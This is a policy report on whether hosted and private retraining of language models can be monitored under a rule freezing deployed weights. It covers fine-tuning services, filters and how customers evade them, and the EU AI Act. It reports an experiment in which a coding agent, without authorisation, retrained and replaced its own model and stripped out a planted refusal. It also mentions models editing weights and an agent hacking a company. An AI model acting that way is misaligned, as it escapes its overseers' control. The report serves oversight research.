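A company that trains models for paying customers can check the training data, because it has to pass through the company's machines. The company could in principle apply a frozen-weights rule to thousands of customers whom a regulator would struggle to find one by one. As of 2026, OpenAI is closing its service for fine-tuning GPT models, while Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has been adding models to Tinker, a more flexible service.

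### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI's customers uploaded a file of examples, and OpenAI used it to train a private version of a GPT model. Customers could use the model through OpenAI but never received its weights. OpenAI is closing the service in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its list of products being withdrawn. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start. On 2 July, OpenAI also shut out customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers can no longer create training jobs.

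Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI has scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026. It normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but reserves the right to give less for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI holds every copy of the fine-tuned models, so it can withdraw all of them.

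OpenAI gave commercial reasons for the shutdown. In an email to developers quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), it said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses require fine-tuning. Nothing in the email suggests that OpenAI considered customer training too dangerous. Customers on OpenAI's forum guessed that it was saving money or short of chips. Customers already couldn't fine-tune its newest models. According to a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, they could train only variants of GPT-4.1 on examples and only o4-mini by reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both date from April 2025.

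If OpenAI is right about demand, most customers would lose little under a ban on hosted updates. Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools. Voss thinks a few companies, including Cursor, are training more than ever on their own products, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a fixed model. Arize and Tessl, the company that published the article, both profit from the second approach. But Voss's claim fits OpenAI's account, and it suggests that the customers who would lose most without hosted training are those doing what a frozen-weights rule is meant to stop.

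Customers can still train some other closed models. Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through its Vertex AI service and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. In 2025 Amazon also offered fine-tuning of its own Nova models, and Microsoft offered it for some OpenAI models through its Azure cloud. OpenAI's timetable covers its own platform and does not specify whether Microsoft will follow.

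### Tinker's four operations

Tinker gives the customer much more control than OpenAI's service did. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* explains that the customer writes a program that runs on an ordinary computer and sends instructions to the company's chips, and that four of these instructions carry out most of the training.

The program calls forward_backward to send a batch of examples. Tinker works out the gradient and adds it to any gradient it has already stored:

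g ← g + ∇ℓ(A, batch)

Here A stands for the numbers in the customer's adapter, and so far they have not changed. A call to optim_step changes them. In its simplest form the step is

A ← A − ηg

where η again sets the step size. A call to sample produces answers from the trained model, and save_state stores the adapter together with the optimiser's own records, so that the customer can pick up the training later. The customer decides how often to do each of these, and when to refresh the snapshot that produces the answers.

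Every run on Tinker trains an adapter and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. This lets many customers share the same chips, as The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* noted at the launch in October 2025. This separation would also help an inspector, because each customer's changes are stored in a separate file from the shared base model.

The models on offer range in size from one billion to over a trillion weights. They include Moonshot's Kimi, on which Cursor built Composer 2, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. A customer whom OpenAI no longer allows to fine-tune GPT-4.1 can therefore train gpt-oss on another company's service.

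In July 2026 Thinking Machines added its own model, Inkling, to Tinker. It has 975 billion weights but uses only 41 billion for each token, a design called mixture of experts. The company admits that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today" but argues that it is a good base for customisation (quoted in Willison 2026, *Inkling*). According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, the company published the weights at the same time, so customers could train Inkling on Tinker or take it elsewhere.

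The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reported on 6 November that customers could initially get the company's next model only through Tinker. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety tests. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains why hosted access comes first. A company that hosts fine-tuning can monitor what customers do, keep its guardrails in place and revoke access, but it can do none of this once the weights are public.

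Customers can also download any checkpoint they save on Tinker, which is its biggest difference from OpenAI's service. Thinking Machines can refuse to continue a training run, but it cannot recall an adapter that a customer has already downloaded. An adapter does not work without its base model, though, so if that model's weights are closed, the host can still make the adapter unusable by cutting off access to the model.

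### Tinker's examples of continual learning

Thinking Machines advertises continual learning as one of Tinker's uses and gives two examples. The first, from a company called Trajectory, involves agents that work on long tasks. By the time feedback on such a task arrives, training may already have changed the agent's weights, so the feedback applies to an older version. Trajectory developed a training method that stays stable when feedback is late. The method raised gpt-oss-120b's completion rate on a benchmark of professional work from 5 to 25 per cent.

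Cursor's method needed fresh feedback after every step. If Trajectory's method also works on live products, a company could retrain monthly on old conversations, and a minimum interval between versions would disrupt continual learning less than it would have disrupted Composer's training.

In the second example, researchers at MIT tackled catastrophic forgetting. Their method has the model produce its own answers, guided by expert demonstrations, then trains it on those answers. Trained this way, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model reached 70.6 per cent accuracy at using software tools, against 63.2 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. Its average score on six older abilities went from 65.5 per cent before training to 65.4 after, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 56.0.

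Both are research results that Thinking Machines picked to promote its service. They address two practical reasons why companies have avoided building products that learn from their customers, though neither result involves such a product.

### What the example run costs

Tinker charges by the token, at a rate that depends on the model. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists the training prices that took effect on 17 July 2026. Huynh's employer, Beam, rents out chips and competes with Tinker. The last column below gives the cost of training on 100 million tokens, the amount used in the example adapter run.

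| Model | Price per million training tokens | Cost of 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.44 | $44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.74 | $74 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $4.10 | $410 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $4.84 | $484 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $6.60 | $660 |

Tinker's list has no ordinary 70-billion-weight model like the one in the example, because Tinker retired its Llama models in June. Qwen3.6-27B, like the example model, uses every weight to process each token. If its price rose in proportion to size, the run would cost about $1,060. That is roughly ten times the $80 to $103 for rented chips, though the customer avoids setting up the machines. The mixture-of-experts models are cheap for their size because Tinker charges for the weights in use. Adapting Kimi costs less than half the $1,060 estimate.

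Using the trained model costs extra. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists $4.05 per million generated tokens for Inkling and $1.00 for Inkling 2 Small.

Huynh reports that new users get $150 in free credit, enough to train gpt-oss-120b on 100 million tokens twice. Tinker also charges nothing for idle time, so a hundred jobs of a million tokens each cost the same as one job of 100 million. Updating Kimi on a million tokens every night would cost $4.84 per update, or about $1,770 a year.

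### What the host can see and refuse

The operator of such a service knows something about who its customers are. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) requires customers to give accurate account details, forbids them to hide their identity, and has them confirm that they are not on American sanctions lists. But these are promises by the customer, and someone with a false name and a working payment card could go undetected for a while.

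The company also has access to the data. It reserves "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor use, by software or by staff, but promises not to train its own models on customers' material. It can suspend a customer immediately over a security risk, suspected fraud or a breach of its rules, and can end the contract at any time with written notice. These powers would let it stop updates that a frozen-weights law forbade. It currently has no duty to stop them, and its terms explicitly allow customers to use trained models in commercial products.

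The host can see the training data but not necessarily where it came from. In reinforcement learning, the customer's own program scores the answers and sends Tinker the results, and a score based on a real user's complaint looks the same as one from a practice exercise. If the host also serves the finished model, it can check whether texts in the training batches match recent conversations. But a match proves little, because reinforcement learning normally consists of sampling answers from the model and then training on them. If the customer downloads the adapter and serves it elsewhere, the host has a record of the training but not of the conversations.

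The timing of jobs is more revealing. Suppose a customer's program loads the previous day's checkpoint at two o'clock every morning, trains on a million new tokens, saves the result and updates the model that answers requests. Researchers also resume old runs, but they seldom do it at the same hour every day for months. The host could record this pattern without reading the training data. An inspector could then ask the customer where the tokens came from.

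The host holds each checkpoint before the customer can download it, so it could also test the altered model before releasing it. OpenAI's service did something similar, running automatic safety tests on a fine-tuned model before the customer could use it. On Tinker, running such tests after every step would slow down the training loop, but the host could sensibly run them before a download or before the model starts answering the public.

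A law could require hosts to keep a copy of every adapter that a customer puts into service. The copies would be cheap to store. Huynh gives Tinker's storage price as $0.10 per gigabyte a month, and the example adapter takes up about 0.55 gigabytes, so a year of nightly copies would take up about 200 gigabytes and cost about $20 a month. The training data is more sensitive. Thinking Machines keeps customers' content only for as long as necessary to provide the service and comply with the law, so without a legal duty to retain the data, this evidence might be gone before an inspector arrived.

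The contract makes customers responsible for their datasets and for how they use their models, and requires them to cover the company's losses if someone sues over either. This helps with attribution, because a named customer has accepted responsibility, but it also gives the host less reason to monitor customers closely. To make hosts act as gatekeepers, a law would have to hold them liable for ignoring obvious signs of forbidden updates, regardless of their contracts.

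### Small jobs that add up

Continual learning on Tinker needs no special product. If A₀ is the adapter on the first day and D₁, D₂ and so on are each day's data, the customer's program computes

A₁ = train(A₀, D₁), A₂ = train(A₁, D₂), … , Aₙ = train(Aₙ₋₁, Dₙ)

Each line is an ordinary fine-tuning job, and save_state carries the result over to the next job. After 100 days at a million tokens a day, the adapter has been trained on 100 million tokens, as many as in the example run. If the data came from users and each new adapter was deployed, the customer has run a small version of Cursor's cycle on rented machines.

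A rule applied to each job separately would miss this. The host would have to treat a checkpoint and every later checkpoint trained from it as a single training run. It can do that as long as the customer resumes from files stored on the host's service. If the customer downloads A₅₀ and continues training with another company, the project will appear to have stopped at the first host and just begun at the second.

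Small jobs also make harmful data harder to screen. Many researchers have removed models' refusals by fine-tuning, so a host has good reason to check what customers train on. A host that receives the complete dataset can look for a pattern across thousands of examples before training starts. Tinker's customers instead send batches during training, and a batch may be very small.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a filter gives every example a suspicion score. Harmless examples average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A malicious customer writes examples that look almost innocent and average only 0.2. If the host judges each example separately and sets its threshold so that it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, it will catch 1.7 per cent of the malicious ones, which is hardly better than flagging at random. But an average over n examples varies less than a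 single score, and the customer's average stands out from zero by

z = 0.2 × √n

standard errors. With 400 examples z is 4, and a host that tolerates the same rate of false alarms would catch about 95 per cent of such datasets. Mixing in ordinary material helps the customer a great deal. If only one example in ten is malicious, the average falls to 0.02, and the host needs about 40,000 examples to be equally sure.

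A host that receives examples one at a time could keep a running average for each customer and eventually reach the same certainty. By then the model would have trained on most of the examples, and the customer may have downloaded it. The method also works only if the host can tell which examples belong together. If a customer split 400 examples evenly across four accounts, the host would get four weak signals unless it linked the accounts through a payment card or an address.

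The text alone may not reveal what the model is learning, either. When a customer trains by reinforcement learning, a polite refusal teaches the model to refuse more often if its score is positive and less often if its score is negative. A filter that checked only the text would pass both, so the host would have to screen the scores together with the text.

None of these filters would show whether an update broke a frozen-weights rule. Harmless customer-service conversations would pass them all, yet training on them would be forbidden if they came from the deployed model. A host could look for typical signs of live traffic, such as timestamps, typing errors and thumbs-up ratings, but a customer who wanted to hide the source could have another model rewrite the conversations first.

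### American proposals to identify cloud customers

The American government has proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks must verify theirs. An executive order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to write the rules, in order to stop hackers abroad from working through American machines. A second order, in October 2023, added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

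The Commerce Department published a proposed rule covering both in January 2024. Providers would have to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and have a way to tell which customers were foreign. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place. By mid-2025 the department had not issued a final rule.

Even if it had taken effect, it would have been poorly suited to small updates. The 2023 order set its interim reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, about 2.4 million times as many as the example run takes. American customers would have had to show only that they were not foreign.

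It is also doubtful whether the proposal would have covered Tinker. The 2021 order defined the covered services as ones on which customers can run software of their choosing, but Tinker's customers run their programs on their own computers and send the host instructions from a fixed set. Thinking Machines relies on other companies' infrastructure for some or all of the service. A cloud company required to identify its customer could truthfully name Thinking Machines without knowing who had trained the adapter. A rule meant to trace updates would have to apply to the company that takes the training orders and cover domestic customers as well.

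Verified identities would help most with the split accounts described above, since a host could add up one person's jobs across all their accounts. Hosts would also have to share records with each other or with a regulator to follow a customer from one host to another.

### Where a refused customer could go

Nobody appears to have published figures on what customers do after a training host turns them away. OpenAI's closure would be a good case to study, because it shut out whole groups of customers on known dates. OpenAI's explanation suggests that many would switch to better prompts. Some probably moved to Tinker or similar services, but the success stories on Tinker's website do not mention customers who came from OpenAI.

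Customers can move their work off Tinker. Huynh notes that Tinker exports adapters in a standard format that other services can run, but to continue training elsewhere, customers must rewrite code that uses Tinker's own instructions. Sometimes they don't need to do even that, because Baseten, another training host, offers functions with the same names as Tinker's, including forward_backward and optim_step. Baseten also lets customers download their checkpoints. A tool called retrain can run a training job either on Tinker or on the user's own chips.

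A customer refused by a provider has little financial reason to give up on training. Huynh estimates that training an 8-billion-weight model on a rented chip costs about $0.09 per million tokens, against $0.40 on Tinker before the July price increase. The comparison favours his employer and leaves out the labour of setting up the run, which is most of what Tinker's customers pay to avoid. A small business without an engineer might well give up, but someone who has already written a training program probably would not.

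The behavior of OpenAI's former customers would also only partly predict how people respond to a ban. They lost a convenience and had no particular reason to evade anyone, whereas a company whose product depended on nightly updates would have a strong reason to evade a ban. A regulator could learn more by requiring hosts to report refusals and checking whether the same payment details or adapter files appeared at other hosts within a few months.

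A refusal is more effective when the customer cannot get the base model anywhere else. If Google stopped a customer from fine-tuning Gemini, that customer would have to switch to a different model. A customer refused by Tinker can download Inkling the same day and train it elsewhere. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) still binds anyone who downloads or modifies the weights, but the company would no longer have an account to suspend or a training log to read.

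## Irregular's experiment: open-weight models retrained by whoever runs them

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can retrain it without asking anyone, and the model may even be retrained when nobody at the company asked for it. In September 2026, Irregular, an Israeli company that tests the security of AI models, published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. The paper describes an experiment in which a coding agent with a routine repair job retrained the model it ran on. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) covers Irregular's part in that year's incidents with models from several large developers.

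### The repair job

Companies that host their own models often use one capable model for several purposes. Irregular built a small system like this with Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. One running copy powered a coding agent that could read files and run commands. Another powered an application that translated plain English requests into a database query language called kelp. Both copies loaded their weights from the same checkpoint.

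Irregular had invented kelp, and the application at first scored 0 per cent on a set of test queries, so any later success would have to come from the agent's repair. Irregular told the agent that users kept getting wrong answers to kelp queries and asked it to make sure the application could handle them. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the request ended with "You have full shell access", so the agent could run any command on the machine. The request did not mention training, changing weights or installing a new model.

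The agent concluded that the shared model was the source of the problem, so it fine-tuned the model and replaced the old version with the retrained one. From then on, the application ran on the new weights, and so did any coding agent that started afterwards. The agent could instead have changed the application's code, perhaps by adding a description of kelp to the instructions the model read with each request.

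Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the files suggested training. They were less reliable at completing the full update, from training to a working replacement.

Irregular set up this scenario in a secured test environment. It put the weights, the training tools and the means of installing a new model within the agent's reach, and it chose a language the model did not know. The experiment shows that an agent can do this, but it is weak evidence of how often agents do so in ordinary companies. It may never happen at a company that keeps its training tools on separate machines.

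### What the retrained model learned and lost

Irregular also planted six made-up values in the training material to see whether the new model would absorb them. Without access to the original files, the model could later reproduce three: an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), an email address and a home address. Once the values were in the weights, they were available to every service that used the model, and the company could not simply delete them the way it could delete a note.

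In another test, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about a list of fictional competitors. It then told the agent that the application was refusing too many of its users' questions. The agent ran on the same model, so it could not ask itself for the forbidden answers. Instead, it wrote a short program that contained the competitors' names and generated training examples in a loop. Training on these examples removed the refusal.

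The agent removed a refusal in response to a complaint about refusals, which makes the result less surprising. A human engineer might have done the same, but might also have asked whether someone had put the refusal there on purpose. The retrained model would have passed a test of whether it now answered users' questions, but failed one that compared it with the original on questions it was supposed to refuse.

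Irregular points out that training a model and installing it may each be legitimate engineering tasks, but together they produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. It wants companies to decide whether an agent may modify the model at all, and to evaluate and approve any retrained model before using it.

A company could enforce the first of these by storing the weights where the agent can read them but not overwrite them. For the second, the program that serves the model could refuse to load any file whose hash is missing from an approved list. Neither measure would stop an agent with full control of the machine, since it could change the permissions or edit the list. Someone would have to keep the approved list on a system the agent cannot reach.

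A frozen-weights rule would need careful wording to cover this case. If the agent had trained on users' queries, the result would have been an in-deployment weight update, even though no person had ordered any training. The company would still be the obvious party to hold responsible, but a rule that applied only to deliberate retraining would exempt it and reward companies for not monitoring their agents.

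### Equipment for a private training run

Anyone who wants to retrain a model has plenty of software to choose from. *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (Anthony, 2026) describes OpenRL, a tool from Google's GKE Labs that runs reinforcement learning on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing groups of machines. Another option is retrain, the tool that also works with Tinker.

A single developer can do useful work with such methods. Bansal (2026), in *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres*, retrained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to advise a database called Postgres on how to carry out searches. For each search, the model proposed four strategies, and the database timed them against its own default plan. The rewards in Bansal's example fit the formula

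reward = ln(default time ÷ new time)

The default plan took 118 milliseconds. A strategy that took 74 milliseconds earned a score of +0.47, and one that took 163 earned −0.32. The database supplied the scores, so the method needs no human ratings. A company that ran this method on its live customers' searches and installed the result would have built a product that learns in use.

Retraining can also work with little data. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on 3,000 tasks using tools such as calendars and customer databases. The model's pass rate on a separate benchmark rose from 15.8 to 31.9 per cent by the looser of two pass marks, and from 7.7 to 17.3 per cent by the stricter one. The researchers work for Scale, which sells training data, and credit much of the gain to the quality of their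 dataset.

The example adapter run, with its 70-billion-weight model and 100 million tokens, needs more equipment than these projects but less than a data centre. The main obstacle is memory. Snowflake's *Fine-Tuning Has Changed* describes a method called QLoRA, which stores the fixed base weights in compressed form while the trainer adjusts only the adapter. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, the base model takes up

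70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 gigabytes

The adapter has about 273 million numbers. Training typically needs around 16 bytes for each, to hold the number, its gradient and the optimiser's records, which adds 4.4 gigabytes. The total of about 39 gigabytes fits easily on one H100, which has 80. It would also just fit on two 24-gigabyte gaming cards, leaving about 9 gigabytes for the text being processed.

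Gaming cards are slower. If each sustained 5 × 10¹³ operations per second, the pair would finish the run in three to five days. They would draw about a kilowatt, roughly as much as a small electric heater.

Skill has so far been a bigger barrier than equipment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but identifies highly motivated users as a concern. Coding agents are reducing the skill needed. Irregular's agent did the work of a training engineer. The Decoder's *Amazon brings agentic fine-tuning to SageMaker* reports that Amazon already sells an assistant that takes a plain-language request, chooses a training method, prepares the data and starts the job.

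### SEAL: a model that writes its own lessons

Irregular's agent worked out for itself how to retrain its model. Researchers at MIT had already trained models to get better at retraining themselves. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, SEAL. Given some new material, the model writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and can also specify settings such as the size of each training step. A program then fine-tunes the model according to the self-edit.

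Two loops make this work. In the inner loop, the program trains an adapter on the self-edit E and tests the changed model on a task:

W′ = train(W, E)

reward = 1 if W′ does better on the task, otherwise 0

In the outer loop, the program collects the self-edits that earned a reward and trains the model to write more self-edits like them. Over many rounds, the model learns which kinds of self-edit improve it.

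One test used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. A Llama model with 1 billion weights generated self-edits, which specified options such as rotating or flipping the example grids and the number of passes through the data. The researchers used 11 puzzles for training and tried 15 self-edits on each, so every round required training and testing 165 altered copies of the model.

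They then tried five self-edits on each of eight new puzzles. After SEAL's training, 29 of the 40 self-edits (72.5 per cent) led to a correct answer. Without that training, 20 per cent did. The plain model, given examples but no weight updates, solved none. The researchers had picked puzzles that the small model could solve with ideal settings, which makes these figures look better than they are. Settings designed by hand still beat SEAL.

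The second test is closer to what a product would need. The model read a passage of text, wrote out its implications and trained on them. It then answered questions without seeing the passage. Accuracy rose from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent, slightly higher than when the model trained on material written by OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1.

SEAL was still prone to catastrophic forgetting. When the researchers had the model absorb one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. That is a serious flaw in an assistant meant to learn every day for a year. However, the later MIT method that Thinking Machines advertises preserved older skills almost completely in a different setting.

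Work in 2026 has given models more freedom. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed template that specified what kind of training data SEAL's model should write, and let the model choose both the data and the main settings. They studied only one round of self-improvement. *SIA-W* describes an agent that first improves its own tools and instructions, then retrains its weights on feedback from the task. On LawBench, where the task was to identify the correct legal charge, doing both scored 16 percentage points higher than improving only the tools and instructions. This is some evidence that changes to text and software cannot fully replace weight updates, at least on a narrow task with clear right answers.

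### Updates without a training run

All of these methods compute gradients, so an inspector with access to the machine could in principle look for training. This inspection would miss the direct edits by Fan and colleagues, whose 27-billion-weight model improved by overwriting some of its own weights. They emphasise that the process uses only forward passes, the same computation a model performs when it answers a question. A log of the chip's activity would therefore look much like a log of ordinary use.

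For now, few models can do this. In the same family, the 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. The 27-billion-weight model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions where edits were checked on reserved problems. It also repaired a copy of itself after the researchers overwrote part of one layer with noise, which suggests that it can locate a fault as well as adjust a setting. The Rio Times notes that the paper recommends human approval of every model produced this way.

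A larger model can also edit a small model's weights. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, according to The Rio Times. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* adds that Astra was fixing a known bug, and quotes the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who thinks it had probably learned the skill from earlier experiments by humans. OpenAI could in principle refuse such requests to Astra, but it cannot control an open-weight model that does the same job.

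### Licences

Publishers of open-weight models could forbid retraining in their licences, but no major publisher appears to do so. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, both of which let anyone modify the work. Meta's Llama licences are more restrictive, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, but they also allow users to make modified versions.

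A licence that banned retraining would not count as open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, requires licences to permit modifications and derived works. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI also includes the freedom to modify a system for any purpose. A narrower ban on training with live user data would also conflict with these definitions, which do not allow restrictions on particular uses. Publishers could still offer weights on such terms if they did not call them open source.

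The terms would apply only to new releases. Apache 2.0 grants its permissions irrevocably, so OpenAI cannot withdraw them from people who already have gpt-oss. Standard licences that restrict changes can also allow private ones. The current Creative Commons NoDerivatives licence forbids people to share an adapted version but lets them make one in private, as a self-hosting company would.

A publisher would also have to find violators and sue them. This is feasible against a company like Cursor, whose users discovered which model Composer 2 was built on. Suing a hobbyist would hardly be worthwhile, even if the publisher could identify one. Publishers also have little reason to try, because many of them, like Thinking Machines with Inkling, release weights so that people will build on them.

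Withholding the weights works better. Alibaba made Qwen popular by giving its models away, but by the time it released Qwen3.7-Max, it was offering its newest flagships only through its own cloud. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours* dates the last open flagship to February 2026. Customers of a closed Qwen model can retrain it only if Alibaba lets them. Anyone who downloaded an earlier open model can keep retraining it, so withholding becomes more effective only as the old models become obsolete.

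### Weights that resist retraining

Some researchers try to make the weights themselves hard to alter. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses one such method, Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. During development, a program repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model on harmful material. It then adjusts the starting weights so that the attack achieves less. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights W that minimise

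error on ordinary tasks(W) + λ × harmful ability(attack(W))

Here attack(W) stands for the weights after the simulated retraining, and λ sets how much the developer cares about resistance compared with ordinary performance.

The second term covers only harmful abilities, so a model defended this way can still learn a great deal. *Beyond the Binary* describes the aim as protection that preserves a model's intended uses, and calls such methods promising but at an early stage. That aim is right for a publisher worried about weapons. But a frozen-weights rule would also forbid a shop from training its model on last week's harmless customer conversations, and TAR would not prevent that training.

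The protection is limited even against harmful retraining. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), some models withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Larger models cost more to attack. If each step of the example adapter run used 128,000 tokens, the run would take about 780 steps. At that rate, an attacker who needed 10,000 steps would pay roughly $1,000 to $1,300 for rented chips, about 13 times the cost of the original run. That price would deter some hobbyists but few companies.

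Attackers also have methods other than ordinary fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests of how well models resist tampering, includes attacks that find the pattern in a model's internal state associated with refusing and suppress it. It also cites evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. This supports the worry behind the frozen-weights rule, since a company could damage a model's refusals unintentionally. Few publishers report how well their models withstand tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

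Blocking all learning would be even harder, because a developer can simulate attacks on a list of dangerous subjects but not every task a future user might want to teach. Even if the base weights resisted every change, a user could train a second, smaller model to correct the first one's answers. Regulators would then have to decide whether the two models counted as one.

### What remains visible on private hardware

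A person who retrains a model at home leaves few traces. The site that supplied the base model may have a record of the download, but downloading is legal, and the record doesn't show what the person did with the model afterward. Five days of training would look the same on an electricity bill as five days of video games. The finished adapter is a file of about half a gigabyte that the owner never has to send to anyone.

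Some private runs depend on outside services. Dumitru and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score their model's attempts, so Anthropic received a stream of requests to grade another model's work. A provider could look for such requests, although grading is also a common way to test a model without training it. Someone could avoid notice by using an open-weight model as the judge instead.

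Retraining is much easier to detect when the operator offers the model to the public, because outsiders can then compare its answers with those from the published weights, as Gao and colleagues did with Llama.

Companies that use a retrained model only internally fall between the two. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s AI agent went ‘rogue’ and hacked another company* explains why a company might prefer its own servers. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, commercial models refused to examine the attackers' tools. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own machines so that no credentials or attack data left the company. Running a model this way would also hide any retraining from outsiders.

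But a company like Hugging Face has a known address, staff who could report a violation, and customers who can demand an audit. It probably keeps installation logs for its own purposes, and a law could also require it to keep a dated list of model hashes. The company could use that list to detect an agent that had replaced its model without permission. An individual has none of these records and no colleagues who could report a violation.

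A legislator could therefore cover companies above a certain size and leave private users alone. Meta's licence already singles out large operators, with a threshold of 700 million users, but a sensible threshold for a frozen-weights rule would be far lower. Exempting hobbyists who retrain models only for their own use would do little harm. The exemption would matter more if a retrained model helped someone commit a crime, but a person planning that is unlikely to obey a rule about weights, and the police would have better reasons to investigate than a breach of that rule.

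## The EU AI Act: a law that reaches models changed after release

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already regulates AI products that change after people start using them. It binds companies that sell AI systems and organisations that use them professionally, but places almost no duties on people who use AI only in their private lives. The Act does not require a model's weights to stay frozen after release. Under the definition in Article 3, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The legislators expected some products to learn in use and wrote rules for managing that learning.

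The strictest of these rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or acts as a safety component in a regulated product. Lighter rules apply to general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### High-risk systems that keep learning

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) must show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. This procedure is called a conformity assessment. The provider has to repeat it after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that

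- happens after the system is on the market or in service,
- was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment, and
- either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

Article 43(4) then exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that this covers systems that adapt automatically. The exemption works much like the FDA's change control plans, and a system that retrained itself every night could operate for years under one assessment.

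CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies these provisions to hypothetical cases. CERRE is a research centre in Brussels, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or commented on the project. In one case, a retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants and regularly retrains it on the last twelve months of applications. This routine retraining may slightly shift how the system scores different demographic groups. CERRE does not decide whether the retraining is a substantial modification, because that depends on what the original assessment anticipated.

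Suppose that, according to the documentation, the system will retrain monthly and the shares of men and women it shortlists will stay within five percentage points of each other. The plan covers a month that ends with a gap of three points, but not one that ends with a gap of eight. After an eight-point gap, the retailer may need a new assessment, even though it followed the same procedure as every other month. An unplanned substantial modification would also make the retailer the system's provider under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties.

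CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A company that listed every kind of retraining it could think of would rarely need a new assessment, but it would have to show that the system stays compliant under all of them. The Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE wrote, so it is unknown how strictly authorities will check this.

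Article 15 also requires developers of systems that learn in use to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The retailer's system could easily develop one, because it learns from records of who did well in the job, and only people it shortlisted could get the job. If it starts out scoring older applicants too low, few of them will be hired, so the records will show few of them succeeding and will appear to support the low scores in the next round of training. The retailer could interrupt the loop by interviewing some applicants at random and training on those results too.

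These provisions depend much more on what a change does to the system than on how the change is made. A new instruction, a lower cut-off score or a replaced safety filter can be a substantial modification as easily as new weights can. An inspector therefore does not have to prove that the weights changed or that the data came from users, the two hardest things to prove under a frozen-weights rule. The inspector does need a test of whether the system still complies, which is feasible for a system with one stated purpose.

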